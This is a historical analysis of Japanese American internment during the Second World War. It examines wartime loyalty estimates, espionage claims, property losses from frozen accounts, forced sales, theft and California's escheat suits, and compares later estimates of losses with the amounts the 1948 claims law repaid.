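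Officials worried most about the Kibei, American-born people of Japanese descent who had gone to school in Japan and returned. The War Relocation Authority's *Japanese Americans Educated in Japan* (1944) reports that 72.7% of American-born people in a 1942 camp sample had never been to Japan, and another 14.4% had only visited. The remaining 12.9% had gone to school there, nearly all of them for at least three years. The share with some schooling in Japan was 27.3% among those aged 20 to 39.

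The Kibei went to Japan and returned for mixed reasons. Parents sent children there to learn the language, to save money, to find a spouse or to prepare for a job in Japan in case American employers turned them away. Some of the children came back to join their families or because they preferred American freedoms, and others to avoid service in the Japanese army. In 1940 the State Department advised American citizens to leave Japan. The WRA warned that it was more dangerous to generalize about the loyalty of the Kibei than about the loyalty of any other part of the Japanese population.

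### The Munson and Ringle reports

In the autumn of 1941, President Roosevelt had his own small intelligence service look into the loyalty of Japanese Americans. The journalist John Franklin Carter ran the service and gave the investigation to Curtis Munson, a wealthy Chicago businessman with no training in intelligence. Munson (1941) concluded in *Japanese on the West Coast* that "there is no Japanese 'problem' on the Coast".

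Munson spent about a week in each of the three naval districts on the coast. He talked to naval and army intelligence officers, the FBI, businessmen, farmers, students, clergy and others, and he sampled the views of selected Japanese. He thought it unwise to mix with the Japanese more widely, because white Americans who had studied the question for fifteen years could tell him more than he would learn in three weeks. His report therefore mostly passes on what officials and other white observers believed.

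The report's best-known figure is also second-hand. Munson wrote that the Nisei were "universally estimated from 90 to 98% loyal" if the Kibei educated in Japan were left out, but he did not say who had made the estimates or how. That exclusion removes many people. If the WRA's sample is a fair guide, more than a quarter of Nisei in their twenties and thirties had been to school in Japan. The Nisei also included many young children, for whom a loyalty rate means very little.

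Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle knew far more about the subject. He had studied Japanese for three years at the embassy in Tokyo, worked in naval intelligence in Hawaii, and handled intelligence in Los Angeles since July 1940. He had also built a network of Nisei informants. *Ringle Report on Japanese Internment* (Ringle, 1942) set out his views on January 26, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor.

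| | Munson, November 1941 | Ringle, January 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| Nisei | 90 to 98% loyal, without the Kibei educated in Japan | At least 75% loyal |
| Issei | Loyalty to Japan much weakened by having settled and raised children in the US | Large majority "passively loyal", unwilling to injure either country |
| Kibei | The element most to be watched, though some came back more attached to the US | Those in Japan from about age 10 to 20 should be treated as enemy aliens, and many detained |
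| Dangerous people | 50 or 60 in each naval district | Under 3% of the total |
| Forecast | Some sabotage, mostly by agents sent from Japan, but no uprising | Sabotage and riots if people kept losing their livelihoods |

The two estimates of Nisei loyalty are closer than they look. If 12.9% of Nisei were Kibei and all of them had been disloyal, Munson's range would imply that 78 to 85% of all Nisei were loyal, which is consistent with Ringle's "at least 75%". But their agreement adds little evidence, because Munson drew on naval intelligence and singled out Ringle's judgement for praise, and Ringle wrote that he heartily agreed with Munson.

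Ringle's evidence for the 75% figure included the JACL oath, the information Nisei leaders had volunteered against suspected subversives, the renunciations of Japanese citizenship, and Japanese consular staff's distrust of the Nisei. This evidence is relevant, but it doesn't yield a percentage. Ringle had formed his opinion largely through the JACL, whose members were probably more attached to the United States than other Nisei were. Neither man defined loyalty or surveyed a representative group, so these figures are best read as informed opinion.

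Munson's and Ringle's counts of dangerous people have a slightly better basis, because the intelligence services kept lists. Munson reported 250 to 300 suspects in each district, but he noted that a speech in favour of Japan at a banquet was enough to get someone listed. Officers privately thought that only 50 or 60 per district were really dangerous. Across three districts, that is 150 to 180 people, or fewer than two in every thousand Japanese Americans on the coast. Ringle's upper limit for the whole country was much higher, at 3,500 according to the commission. A transcript of his report gives about 300, but 3,500 fits his 3% far better.

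Ringle trusted the Issei less than later accounts often suggest. He thought most of them might well do some quiet observation for Japan if it were convenient, and he wanted to detain members of several patriotic societies immediately, whether or not they were citizens. Munson wanted the government to take control of Issei businesses and hand them to Nisei, who would police their parents. Both men nonetheless opposed mass removal.

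Roosevelt may never have read Munson's full report. Carter (1941) picked out five points for him in *Memorandum on C.B. Munson's Report 'Japanese on the West Coast'*. The first was that a few Japanese in the United States would still turn themselves into human bombs, and the last was that dams, bridges and harbours were unguarded. Carter included Munson's view that most local Japanese were loyal or would at worst keep quiet, but left out the estimate of 90 to 98%.

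Both men believed that loyalty depended partly on how people were treated. In remarks on Hawaii excerpted in *The Munson Report*, Munson observed that Japanese there mistrusted white people less than those on the mainland did. Ringle maintained that his estimates would remain true only as long as people could support themselves. A survey of the fishing village on Terminal Island, in Los Angeles Harbor, found that 206 of 477 families could last no more than three months without work. Ringle predicted that mass removal would alienate people and "probably cause a widespread outbreak of sabotage and riot". Later sections discuss the alienation, but the widespread sabotage never happened, even after the government had taken away far more than the land laws had.

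### Spying before Pearl Harbor

Japan spied on the West Coast before the war. In June 1941 the FBI arrested Itaru Tachibana, a Japanese naval officer living in Los Angeles as a language student. His contacts included Toraichi Kono, an Issei who had worked for Charlie Chaplin, and Al Blake, a former American sailor who was secretly helping US naval intelligence. The State Department had Tachibana sent home without a trial. No court convicted Kono of espionage, but the government interned him after Pearl Harbor.

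Ringle had helped break the spy ring by secretly entering the Japanese consulate in Los Angeles. He learned from the raid that Japan preferred white agents and did not trust the Nisei. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover reached the same view from his agency's experience. Two former US Navy men, Harry Thompson and John Farnsworth, had already gone to prison in the 1930s for selling secrets to Japan, and neither was of Japanese descent. The preference was practical, because guards noticed Japanese faces and few Japanese Americans worked near classified papers. But the Tachibana case shows that Japanese intelligence did approach residents of Japanese descent and found at least some willing to deal with it.

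### The decoded cables

The most serious argument that a wider spy network existed relies on MAGIC, the American codebreakers' name for the Japanese diplomatic messages they were reading. David Lowman, a former National Security Agency official, made this argument to Congress in 1984 and later in a book. The columnist Michelle Malkin took it up in *In Defense of Internment* (2004).

Two sets of messages matter most. In January 1941, Tokyo told its diplomats to expand intelligence work in the United States and to make cautious use of Nisei and Japanese residents. In May, the Los Angeles consulate reported having reliable Japanese contacts around the ports of San Pedro and San Diego, and connections with Nisei in the army and in aircraft factories. The Seattle consulate sent a similar message about Nisei draftees.

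Lowman and Malkin argue that Roosevelt and a few senior officials had read these cables, while most of the people who gave reassuring advice, such as Munson, had not. They also argue that the government could not explain its real reasons for the removal without revealing that it had broken the code.

The commission considered the cables in a 1983 addendum and did not change its conclusions. In its January message, Tokyo recommended recruiting others first, including communists, labour union members and non-Japanese aliens, and warned that a slip involving Japanese residents would bring persecution on them. Consular officials named no agents in their replies, and they had an obvious reason to report success because they had just received orders to recruit. Much of the information Japan collected was available to anyone who read newspapers or watched a harbour.

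The claim about Roosevelt's motives is even weaker. In their replies to Malkin, Eric Muller and the historian Greg Robinson cite many other reasons found in the wartime record, especially political pressure and racial suspicion. John McCloy and Karl Bendetsen, the two surviving officials most involved in the decision, testified that they had not based it on actual incidents of espionage or sabotage. Secrecy could explain why nobody cited the cables in 1942, but it isn't evidence that the cables were the deciding factor.

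The cables are good evidence that Japan tried to recruit Japanese Americans, and modest evidence that a few agreed to help. Even if every contact the consuls claimed was real, the number would fall well within Ringle's estimate. The cables do not support the idea that exclusion had made large numbers of Japanese Americans disloyal.

### Niihau and the sabotage rumours

One Nisei, Hawaii-born Yoshio Harada, did commit a clearly disloyal act in the first week of the war. On December 7, 1941, Shigenori Nishikaichi, a Japanese pilot returning from Pearl Harbor, crash-landed on Niihau, a small, isolated Hawaiian island. Local Hawaiians took his gun and papers. The island's only adults of Japanese descent were Harada, his wife Irene and an Issei named Ishimatsu Shintani. Shintani tried to buy back the papers and then fled. Harada helped the pilot seize weapons, take hostages and burn a house. The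 episode ended on December 13, when a Hawaiian couple overpowered and killed the pilot and Harada shot himself.

A navy report the next month cited the incident as a sign that Japanese residents who had seemed loyal might help Japan if its attacks looked successful. Malkin emphasizes it for the same reason. The incident does show that at least one Japanese American helped the enemy. But about 160,000 people of Japanese descent lived in Hawaii, and the circumstances on Niihau were extreme, since an armed pilot was present and the island had no contact with the others. No known evidence links Harada's actions to exclusion from land.

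Elsewhere in Hawaii, large numbers of Japanese Americans helped defend the islands during the attack. Secretary of the Navy Frank Knox nevertheless told reporters on December 15 that Hawaii had seen the "most effective Fifth Column work" of the war, meaning help given to an invader from inside a country, with the possible exception of Norway. Robert Shivers, the head of the FBI in Hawaii, testified that no sabotage occurred during the raid and that prewar espionage had centred on the Japanese consulate. In *Report and Suggestions Regarding Handling Japanese Question on the Coast*, dated December 20, Munson disputed Knox's phrase and stood by his earlier findings. He added that if Shivers now thought he had been wrong, his own report belonged "in the ashcan".

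Army officers on the West Coast remained convinced that a spy network existed. Teaching material from the Japanese Cultural Center of Hawai'i (2013) quotes an army intelligence report of January 21, 1942, which described an espionage net of aliens, Nisei and other nationals, "thoroughly organized and working underground". General John DeWitt, the army's West Coast commander, told the secretary of war that spies were regularly radioing submarines. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored the airwaves, had no active cases of enemy aliens with transmitters. Its staff found that the army and navy were reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. Hoover mocked an earlier scare over sabotaged power lines, which cattle had caused by scratching their backs.

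DeWitt repeated the charges in his final report on the removal. Hoover answered them in a memorandum of February 7, 1944, reproduced in Densho Encyclopedia's *J. Edgar Hoover* (2012). The FBI had investigated the allegations of Japanese espionage on the coast after Pearl Harbor and found no evidence for them. Hoover himself doubted that the Nisei would be loyal in an invasion, which makes his denial more credible.

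### What can be said about convictions

The commission found "not a single documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth column activity" by Japanese Americans or resident Japanese aliens on the West Coast (quoted in Susan Zimmerman's 2022 article for Discover Nikkei). Many people overstate this as a claim about all Japanese Americans, but it does not cover Niihau. It is also hard to reconcile with Kono's arrest, unless "documented" means proved in court.

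The commission wrote that the few people convicted on the mainland of being illegal agents of Japan were "predominantly not ethnic Japanese", which implies that some were. The claim that everyone convicted of working for Japan was white is therefore also wrong. Being an illegal agent could mean failing to register with the government rather than stealing military secrets.

A few Nisei were also convicted of treason or related crimes, though not for espionage or sabotage on the coast. In 1944 a Colorado jury convicted three sisters, who had been confined at the Granada camp, of conspiracy to commit treason for helping two German prisoners of war escape. After the war, courts convicted Tomoya Kawakita of treason for abusing American prisoners in Japan, and Iva Toguri for broadcasting from Tokyo. President Ford pardoned Toguri in 1977, after key witnesses admitted that their testimony was false.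 Kawakita and Toguri had gone to Japan before Pearl Harbor and spent the war there, and the three sisters acted only after the government had removed them from their homes.

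## Was their wartime property confiscated?

Governments confiscated some Japanese American property, but families lost property mainly because they sold it in a hurry, or because tenants neglected it, thieves took it or creditors claimed it while the owners were in camps. The federal government took over Japanese-owned banks and a small number of vehicles and machines, and California took some farmland.

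Nobody recorded how much property was lost in each way. But in 1942 the head of evacuee property at the War Relocation Authority (WRA) estimated that families had left about $200 million worth behind. The recorded seizures of farmland, vehicles and machinery were worth very little by comparison. His estimate appears in the WRA's *The Wartime Handling of Evacuee Property* (1946), the fullest official account. The WRA had inherited the problem from other agencies and had reason to blame them, but it quoted their letters and instructions at length.

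The government could legally have taken much more. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president declare resident aliens enemies and seize their property, but Roosevelt never did this to the Issei as a group.

### Frozen accounts and seized banks

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government immediately froze the bank accounts of Japanese nationals, leaving many families with only the cash in their pockets and homes. It also closed Issei businesses and posted armed guards at them. Employers dismissed Japanese American workers, and some customers feared that buying vegetables from a Nisei would count as trading with the enemy.

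Taylor reports in *The Federal Reserve Bank and the Relocation of the Japanese in 1942* (1983) that the Treasury relented about a week later, after Eleanor Roosevelt intervened. People with no other income could then withdraw $100 a month. Taylor also studied 230 interview records from Sacramento, in which 21 people reported hardship from frozen accounts. Freezing did not change who owned the money, but families without cash were less able to refuse low offers for their other property.

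Vesting went further by transferring ownership to the government. In March 1942 Roosevelt created the Office of Alien Property Custodian, which could take over enemy-owned businesses, patents, land and ships. The Japanese companies it dealt with were mostly trading firms, banks and insurers.

In 1943 the Custodian seized the American assets of the Yokohama Specie Bank. Many Issei had used the bank for savings and for sending money to Japan, and the seizure tied up their deposits. In 1946 Congress provided for paying creditors who were American citizens or residents, and about 7,500 holders of the bank's "yen certificates" filed claims. Some 4,100 of these depositors later sued, according to the case summary on FindLaw, but the Supreme Court did not allow their suit to go ahead until 1967.

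The government also seized some individuals' property. Densho's *Economic losses*, a catalogue of archival documents, lists letters from the family of James Seigo Miwa, who spent the war in Japan. The family was trying to recover his confiscated property from the Office of Alien Property. After an official's decision disappointed them, the attorney general agreed to review the case.

### One businessman, 1941–1945

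The WRA's file on a man it calls Nomura shows how a frozen account could lead to heavy losses even when no agency took ownership of any property. In 1941 Nomura managed a farming company near Fresno, was president of an ice company in Sacramento and owned part of an investment company in San Jose. That December, other people owed him about $62,000.

According to Nomura, Treasury officials took his business records soon after Pearl Harbor. On January 13, 1942, four of them searched his house, and a guard then kept him and his wife inside for about a week. They could not telephone or buy food, and neighbours could not bring them any. After the guard left, they lived mostly on rice for three more weeks. Nomura lost 24 pounds before a federal official he knew arranged for him to withdraw $100 a month.

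In April Nomura gave power of attorney to one of the Treasury men who had been questioning him, in return for 20% of whatever cash was recovered. Nomura did all the collecting himself, but between May and July the agent wrote himself three cheques totalling $2,020.

Nomura was in the Tule Lake camp by August. The agent visited him there and recommended a replacement, the liquidator of a Japanese bank, who would take 15%. Nomura agreed because he was afraid of offending government officials. The new agent spent about $70 of Nomura's money repairing his car, sold it for $750 and took $155 as commission. In November he telephoned to say that fire had destroyed property of the San Jose company. An appraisal that month had valued the property in his care at $12,000. He sold it, machinery included, for $3,000, and the buyer promptly resold it for $8,500.

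In August 1945, the WRA asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury replied that it had already done so in 1942 and had concluded that its men acted in good faith, though not in line with its policy. It had ended the first agent's work but let him keep some of his pay. It added that Nomura had signed a statement that he approached the man voluntarily. That statement is weak evidence of a free choice, since Nomura's money was frozen and officials were calling him in every few days. Only Nomura's word supports the account of hunger, but cancelled cheques and a report to the Treasury in the file confirm the commissions.

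### Selling at a few days' notice

The government barred enemy aliens from keeping guns, short-wave radios and cameras. The San Francisco News (1942) reported the arrest of a woman in Half Moon Bay who had several guns, two cameras and a pair of field glasses. For most families, these items were worth far less than a boat or a business.

The fishing families of Terminal Island lost more than most. The FBI arrested hundreds of the Issei men, and the government barred the remaining aliens from operating their boats. Sons who were citizens could seldom fish without their fathers' help and skill. A fishermen's leader began collecting powers of attorney so he could sell about 45 small boats and support the families with the money.

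On February 10, 1942, posters told the island's aliens to leave by February 16. The next day the president transferred the island to the Navy, which was to give all residents 30 days to leave. Later that week, the Navy gave them 48 hours. Church groups and Quakers brought trucks, but people still had to abandon much of what they owned.

Rumours of confiscation helped dealers buy cheaply. Some dealers told the wives of arrested men that the government was about to seize their household goods, then paid $4 or $5 for refrigerators, stoves and radios worth $50 to $200. San Pedro's police assigned five men to stop the dealers.

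Later removals gave people days or weeks rather than hours, but buyers still knew that the owners had to leave. Former residents described the results to the federal commission of the 1980s, and *Personal Justice Denied* quotes many of them. It includes testimony from a US Employment Service interviewer who had interviewed a woman with three days to dispose of a 26-room hotel. She sold it for the $500 she had been offered. A Los Angeles family with a large nursery gave its stock, itemized at $100,000, to the veterans' hospital next door. These are memories from four decades later, and people with the worst losses may have been the most likely to testify. But the Tolan Committee, a House committee, heard similar reports at its hearings on the coast in February and March 1942.

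Officials urged farmers to keep planting and tending crops as proof of loyalty, and warned that neglect could count as sabotage. One strawberry grower asked for 24 more hours to harvest. When he didn't get them, he ploughed the crop under, and the FBI arrested him. Others left their fields in good order and watched from the camps as prices rose. One family had several acres of celery almost ready to cut, and within weeks of their removal celery was selling for $5 or $6 a crate.

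Cars were the main property that the federal government requisitioned from people in the camps. Owners who had not sold their cars privately could leave them with the government, usually outdoors and uninsured, or offer them to the Army for no more than their wholesale value. Of the 1,905 vehicles the government took into custody, the Army bought 1,469, officials released 319 as the owners asked, and the Army requisitioned the remaining 117. The sales were voluntary in name, but the owners could see their cars deteriorating outside the camps.

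### Three agencies and a power they hardly used

On February 20, 1942, the day after Roosevelt authorized the removal, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy told General DeWitt that he would be responsible for protecting property if local police could not. The Army passed the work to civilian agencies instead.

| Agency | What it handled | Main period | Times it froze property to protect an owner |
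|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco | Homes, businesses, household goods and vehicles | March to December 1942 | None |
| Farm Security Administration (FSA) | Farms and farm machinery | March to August 1942 | One |
| WRA | All types of property | August 1942 to 1946 | None |

The agencies started late. On February 23 the Tolan Committee urged the government to set up a property custodian for the coast at once. The Treasury replied that removal was mainly a social problem, like resettling migrants from the Dust Bowl. It had reversed its position by March 5, and the Reserve Bank opened its first property office four days later.

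The FSA, an Agriculture Department agency that lent money to farmers, had a worse start. On March 15, DeWitt ordered it to take charge of farms, but he had no authority to give it the Treasury's powers over property. Officials in Washington did not resolve this until April 8. A week earlier, Milton Eisenhower, the WRA's first director, had warned the secretary of agriculture that "the Japanese are selling for what they can get".

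The Reserve Bank's main power was to freeze property. Once it declared a farm, shop or truck "Special Blocked Property", nobody could buy, sell or transfer it without a licence from the bank. A creditor could not simply take a tractor, and a landlord could not force a tenant to sell a crop quickly. If persuasion failed, officials could take over property and sell it on fair terms.

A memorandum from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco described freezing property as a "last resort", and the bank's managers told staff that it was seldom if ever justified. They didn't want to prejudge disputes that belonged in court. Field staff could only recommend a freeze to head office. The owner also had to ask for help first, and many owners, who had good reason to distrust the government, never did.

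The FSA's rules were stricter still. Its regional director forbade employees to threaten or even hint at a freeze. The agency froze only one farm, probably the one described in the San Francisco News on April 21, where a landlord had refused to let a Japanese tenant dispose of his share satisfactorily.

The WRA gave a political reason for never using the power. It argued that if the government could stop a citizen of Japanese ancestry from selling at a loss, it might later stop a citizen of Irish ancestry from selling at a profit. This worry about property rights is odd, since the programme was forcing citizens out of their homes. By the time the WRA took over in August 1942, it was too late to prevent most of the damaging sales.

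Both the Reserve Bank and the FSA said the power had discouraged unfair dealing. The bank's claim is plausible, because it had announced the power in the press and described how it would work. The FSA's claim is harder to believe, because its staff could not mention the power in a dispute.

More freezing would probably have prevented some of the worst bargains and repossessions, but it would not have been enough alone, because an owner with a frozen shop still had to leave and needed someone to run it. Witnesses before the Tolan Committee had asked for a custodian to manage property and for Congress to consider postponing taxes and mortgage payments. No agency received the authority and money to do all of this.

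The agencies gave a lot of ordinary help. Federal Reserve History's *The Federal Reserve's Interactions with Japanese Americans during WWII* counts nearly 27,000 interviews with about 10,600 people. In Sacramento, agents stopped creditors from repossessing goods when Japanese American buyers were willing to keep paying. But Taylor finds that only 97 of the 230 cases there had clearly been settled before the owners left. The bank had hired its staff in a rush and put speed ahead of results. Few people replied when it later wrote to ask how their problems had turned out.

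### What happened to stored goods

The Reserve Bank encouraged people to find their own storage and used government warehouses mainly as a fallback. Only 2,867 families stored possessions in the warehouses. Others used churches, empty shops, barns or a locked room in a house they had rented out. Goods in the warehouses were shipped to the camps free, but until January 1943 families had to pay to move anything from private storage into a government warehouse, which many could not afford.

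The Nichiren Buddhist Church in Los Angeles was one such storage site. In June 1943 police found a man inside it after midnight and arrested him, but released him after the woman acting as custodian vouched for him. By early July someone had broken open the trunks and crates and taken every refrigerator, stove, radio, washing machine and sewing machine. Neighbours reported that the custodian had arrived with almost no furniture and left with two truckloads.

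Local police and prosecutors often did little. In Guadalupe, California, the sheriff's office learned in February 1943 that someone had broken into a building where several families stored their goods. There is no sign that it told the owners or any government agency, and the WRA discovered the damage 14 months later. In Los Angeles, the WRA gathered evidence that a man had sold a druggist's shop equipment and kept the money, but the district attorney's office declined to file charges.

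There were exceptions. On Vashon Island, in Washington State, three young men confessed to burning vacant houses, including one that belonged to two brothers serving in the US Army. Each agreed to pay the brothers $1,000.

It is hard to say how common theft was. Taylor cites a postwar survey, reported by the writer Michi Weglyn, which found that 80% of privately stored goods had been broken into or stolen. Taylor could not identify the survey, so the figure is weak evidence. The WRA's examples are better documented, but the agency chose them to illustrate serious losses.

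### Leased farms and unpaid debts

The FSA needed new people to run the farms, many of which were specialized and depended on family labour. By June 1942 it had approved 722 loans, totalling $3.1 million, to people and companies taking them over. The original farmer often leased out the land in return for half of the net profit. But the FSA secured its loan on the whole crop and the machinery, so when money was short it could claim all of it before the farmer received anything.

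Northern Farms, a company set up by a fruit marketer, borrowed $98,077 to operate 20 farms in and around Placer County, California. Only five made a profit in 1942, and the company held $2,017.19 for the families who had leased it those five farms. The FSA demanded that money to cover losses on the other families' land. The local US attorney doubted that a court would allow this, since the government had evicted the families and had seen their leases before making the loan. The agencies were still arguing about it in the spring of 1946.

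In Washington State, another company took over 36 parcels of land with an FSA loan of $60,500. It paid the farmers $19,795 for their equipment and $21,643 as the first half of what it owed for their growing crops. The FSA then took the company's cash when the loan came due, and the company went bankrupt in 1944. William Shimasaki, one of the farmers, had sold the company crops for $4,000 and never received the second $2,000.

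The FSA argued that it had to recover public money and might recover less if it waited another year. But DeWitt had ordered it to secure fair arrangements for the evacuated farmers as well as to collect loans. In December 1942 the WRA's property chief, who had worked on the loan programme, warned against anything that "savors of confiscation". The government used its position as a creditor to take income due to these farmers under their leases, though it did not take their land.

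Unpaid bills caused other losses. Mortgages, property taxes and insurance premiums still came due, and jobs in the camps paid no more than $19 a month. One Seattle family left an apartment house with friends and returned to find it facing foreclosure over three years of unpaid taxes. Others lost insurance policies they were counting on for old age.

Politicians and newspapers claimed that Japanese Americans were hoarding machinery. In January 1943 the Salinas Chamber of Commerce said 500 pieces were idle in its valley, but a WRA survey found five. By the end of that year the government had requisitioned evacuees' farm machinery in only 38 instances.

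### How the land laws made the losses worse

Most Japanese American farmers were tenants, partly because of the land laws, and some occupied their fields under what the WRA called "shadowy arrangements". Tenants who were removed could lose their crop, equipment and lease all at once, and they usually had nothing to come back to. An owner who had leased out a farm could return to it, even if the house was wrecked.

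Two government economists estimated that Japanese Americans owned about 30% of the farmland they held on the coast before the war, and that by the autumn of 1945 they owned less than 25% of that prewar total. This suggests that owners kept up to five-sixths of their land. In one county that Taylor describes, 205 of 416 Japanese American farmers were owners, and only 37 of them had disposed of their property before 1945. There is no matching count for leases, but the WRA reported that many tenants had lost their leases to other farmers.

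The Nishimotos, another family whose name the WRA changed, kept some of their wealth because they had land to sell, which a tenant would not have had. A brother and sister leased out their 694-acre farm in San Joaquin County for $9,000 in 1942 and $10,000 in each of the next two years. Their tenant borrowed $22,050 from the FSA and could not find enough workers to harvest all his tomatoes. The FSA refused to release money for the rent and later took the machinery. The Nishimotos asked $135,000 for the farm and sold it in 1945 for $100,000, which left them $30,000 after debts. They bought a building in Stockton with a hotel and two shops.

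Owning land did not protect it from neglect. Most Japanese American farmers around Florin, near Sacramento, owned their land, and they had grown about 1,600 acres of strawberries between their grapevines. By the spring of 1945, only 30 acres were left. One man found that raiders had taken his doors, windows and floorboards. He still had somewhere to rebuild, and he made a temporary home under the roof of an old barn.

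The land laws kept many farmers as tenants, so they could lose more when they were removed. This makes it hard to separate the laws' effect on their loyalty from the effect of removal.

### California's wartime escheat suits

Escheat was outright confiscation. California had seldom used it before the war. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Escheat suits*, most of the wartime suits came after the owners were in camps.

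In June 1943 California Governor Earl Warren signed a law aimed at Issei who bought land in their children's names. The attorney general set up a special unit that August, and suits followed steadily from mid-1944. In 1945 the legislature added $200,000 for this work and passed a law dividing the proceeds of seized land between the state and the counties, which gave both a financial reason to sue. Washington State's attorney general also filed suits in 1944, but the other coastal states mostly did not follow California's example.

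Some of the land had probably been held illegally. A local newspaper report, *First Step In Campaign To Take Land From Alien Japs Now Held*, describes a Nisei who admitted holding a farm for an Issei for five years as a "dummy" owner, in return for $20 and a necktie. But the state also tried to take land that parents had given to their citizen children, although California's courts had long accepted such gifts.

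One 1944 suit concerned 72 acres in Monterey County, worth about $40,000, which belonged to a Nisei named Toshi Hanazono. The state claimed that an Issei couple, the Ikedas, were really farming the land for themselves. The family was confined at the Poston camp in Arizona and could not pay for a defence. Other inmates started a fund, and people at Poston alone had given more than $4,000 by October.

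Many families who could afford to fight won. Others lost their land by default or accepted a "compromise", in which they paid the state up to half the land's value to keep it. By April 1947 the state had completed five seizures and eleven settlements, worth over $437,000 in all, and about 70 more cases were pending. The National Park Service's *A History of Japanese Americans in California* gives a similar number of suits, almost 80 between 1944 and 1948, but puts the total taken at a quarter of a million dollars. The higher figure fits better with a 1952 court order for California to repay eighteen claimants $548,802, including interest.

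The suits also made title insurance more expensive and made it hard for owners to borrow against land the state might claim, even for families the state never sued. The attorney general dropped the remaining cases after the US Supreme Court decided *Oyama v. California* in January 1948, and appeal courts reversed some judgments the state had already won. Chin and Ratner (2022), in *The End of California's Anti-Asian Alien Land Law*, call the legislature's 1951 decision to authorize repayment remarkable, because the state had taken the land through proper legal procedures and probably could not have been forced to return it.

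### Canada's forced sales

Canada came much closer to general confiscation. Its government removed Japanese Canadians from the coast of British Columbia in 1942, and, without their consent, an official called the Custodian of Enemy Property sold what they had left behind. *Economic Losses of Japanese Canadians After 1941*, a 1985 study by the accountants Price Waterhouse for the National Association of Japanese Canadians, lists 920 houses and other properties sold for $1.68 million, 741 Fraser Valley farms for $836,000 and 1,137 fishing vessels with their gear for $1.83 million, all in Canadian dollars. The farms went to a federal programme for veterans at an average of $1,129 each. Japanese Canadians needed a permit to buy property anywhere in Canada until March 1947, by which time prices had risen sharply. Many Japanese American owners returned to damaged farms and houses in 1945, but most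 Japanese Canadian owners could not return because their property had been sold.

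## How much was lost, and how much did the 1948 claims law repay?

Nobody kept a tally of forced sales in the United States, whereas accountants could add up Canada's because a government office had made them. The most careful estimate, which a consulting firm prepared for the federal commission in 1983, implies that Japanese Americans lost roughly $80 million to $240 million in property and another $108 million to $164 million in income, in 1945 prices. Under the 1948 claims law, the government repaid about $37 million, for property losses only.

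### Why the records are missing

People could bring to camp only what they could carry. As the JACL told Congress in 1954, families had packed food, medicine and clothing instead of account books. They could not leave the books with friends and neighbours either, because the whole community was leaving.

Tax returns would have been the best substitute. But *Personal Justice Denied* reports that when the Justice Department began work on the claims in 1948, it found that the tax authorities had already destroyed most of these families' returns for 1939 to 1942. The government later destroyed most of its other records from 1942 under ordinary rules for disposing of old files. By 1954, the JACL argued, it was almost impossible to accurately value farms, houses and shops as they had stood in 1942.

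Missing records probably caused small losses to be undercounted more than large ones. A company's bank or accountant might still have copies of its papers, while a tenant who had rented land on an oral promise may never have had any papers.

### A survey in Los Angeles

Leonard Broom and Ruth Riemer's *Removal and Return* (1949) gives the most thorough estimate from the period. It puts the median loss among Japanese Americans in Los Angeles at $1,000 in property and $2,500 in income for each adult the government removed. The estimate relies on what people remembered roughly five years later and values lost belongings at their 1941 replacement cost.

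The estimate of $2,500 in lost income is plausible. Lon Hatamiya, who later studied the war's economic effects on Japanese Americans in California, estimated their median income in 1940 at $622 a year, close to the average of $671 to $694 that Broom had found. At that level, $2,500 is about four years of income. Most people were away from the coast for only about three years, but wages rose during the war, so the pay they missed was higher than what they had earned before.

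The property figure is harder to check. Broom and Riemer did not report losses of land and buildings separately, and it is unclear how they calculated them. They also did not separate income from work and income from property. The price of a shop partly reflects the profits a buyer expects from it, so adding its lost profits to the value of the lost shop can count part of the loss twice.

The federal commission used the survey to estimate that full payment for property would have cost about $77 million, which is the median loss of $1,000 multiplied by some 77,000 adults. This is probably too low, because the total depends on the average loss, which a few large losses can raise far above the median. If nine people lose $1,000 each and the tenth loses $50,000, the median loss is $1,000 but the average is $5,900. Some Japanese Americans lost very large sums, including the Los Angeles family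 that gave away $100,000 worth of nursery stock.

### The $400 million figure

The commission called the widely repeated estimate of $400 million in property losses unsubstantiated. Many writers have credited the figure to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which handled urban property during the removal, but the Federal Reserve told the commission it could find no basis for the number in its records. The commission could not find any other source.

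The $400 million figure remained in use after this finding. In June 1983, the JACL's newspaper, Pacific Citizen (1983), printed answers to common questions about redress that still attributed the figure to the Federal Reserve Bank. The answers added ten years of interest at 3%, raising $400 million to $538 million, and concluded that the claims law had repaid only 8.5% of the property losses. A page from California State University, Sacramento still compares the payments with "the Federal Reserve Bank's own estimate". Kutay (2021) writes that the law paid "less than 10 cents on the dollar", which is roughly the ratio of $38 million to $400 million.

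The $400 million figure is also hard to believe as an estimate of property losses. It is twice the $200 million in property that the WRA's property chief thought families had left behind in 1942, and more than five times the value of all the farms they operated on the coast, including rented land. The $200 million does not include things families sold at a loss before they left. But even if families lost everything they left behind, their losses on those sales would have to be about another $200 million to bring the total to $400 million.

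### The 1983 estimate

From February to May 1983, ICF, a Washington consulting firm hired by the commission, studied the losses. To calculate lost income, ICF estimated what the 88,000 adults in the camps would have earned at home and subtracted what they received in camp. It left out the 5,000 to 10,000 people who had moved away from the coast on their own. It put the loss at $108 million to $164 million in 1945 dollars, or about $1,230 to $1,860 per adult.

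That is well below Broom and Riemer's $2,500. One reason may be that ICF counted food and housing in the camps as compensation. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much poorer people became, but it also credits the government for feeding people it had locked up.

For property, ICF re-examined files from the 1948 claims programme and projected the results onto everyone the government had removed. After subtracting what the programme had paid, it estimated the remaining loss at $41 million to $206 million, again in 1945 dollars. The range is wide because the claims are an uncertain measure of actual losses. Some people never filed because their losses were small, they had not heard of the law or they had no documents, while others had a reason to exaggerate.

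ICF expressed the combined loss in four ways, as Pacific Citizen reported:

| How ICF stated the loss | Low | High | Approximate multiple of the 1945 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 dollars | $149 million | $370 million | 1 |
| 1983 dollars, adjusted for inflation only | $810 million | $2 billion | 5.4 |
| 1983 dollars, with interest at corporate bond rates | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 8.3 |
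| 1983 dollars, with inflation plus 3% interest a year | $2.5 billion | $6.2 billion | 16.8 |

All four rows describe the same loss. Prices rose about 5.45-fold between 1945 and 1983, so $370 million in 1945 had the buying power of about $2.02 billion in 1983. The last row adds interest of 3% a year above inflation for 38 years, which multiplies that amount by about 3.07 (1.03³⁸) to give $6.2 billion.

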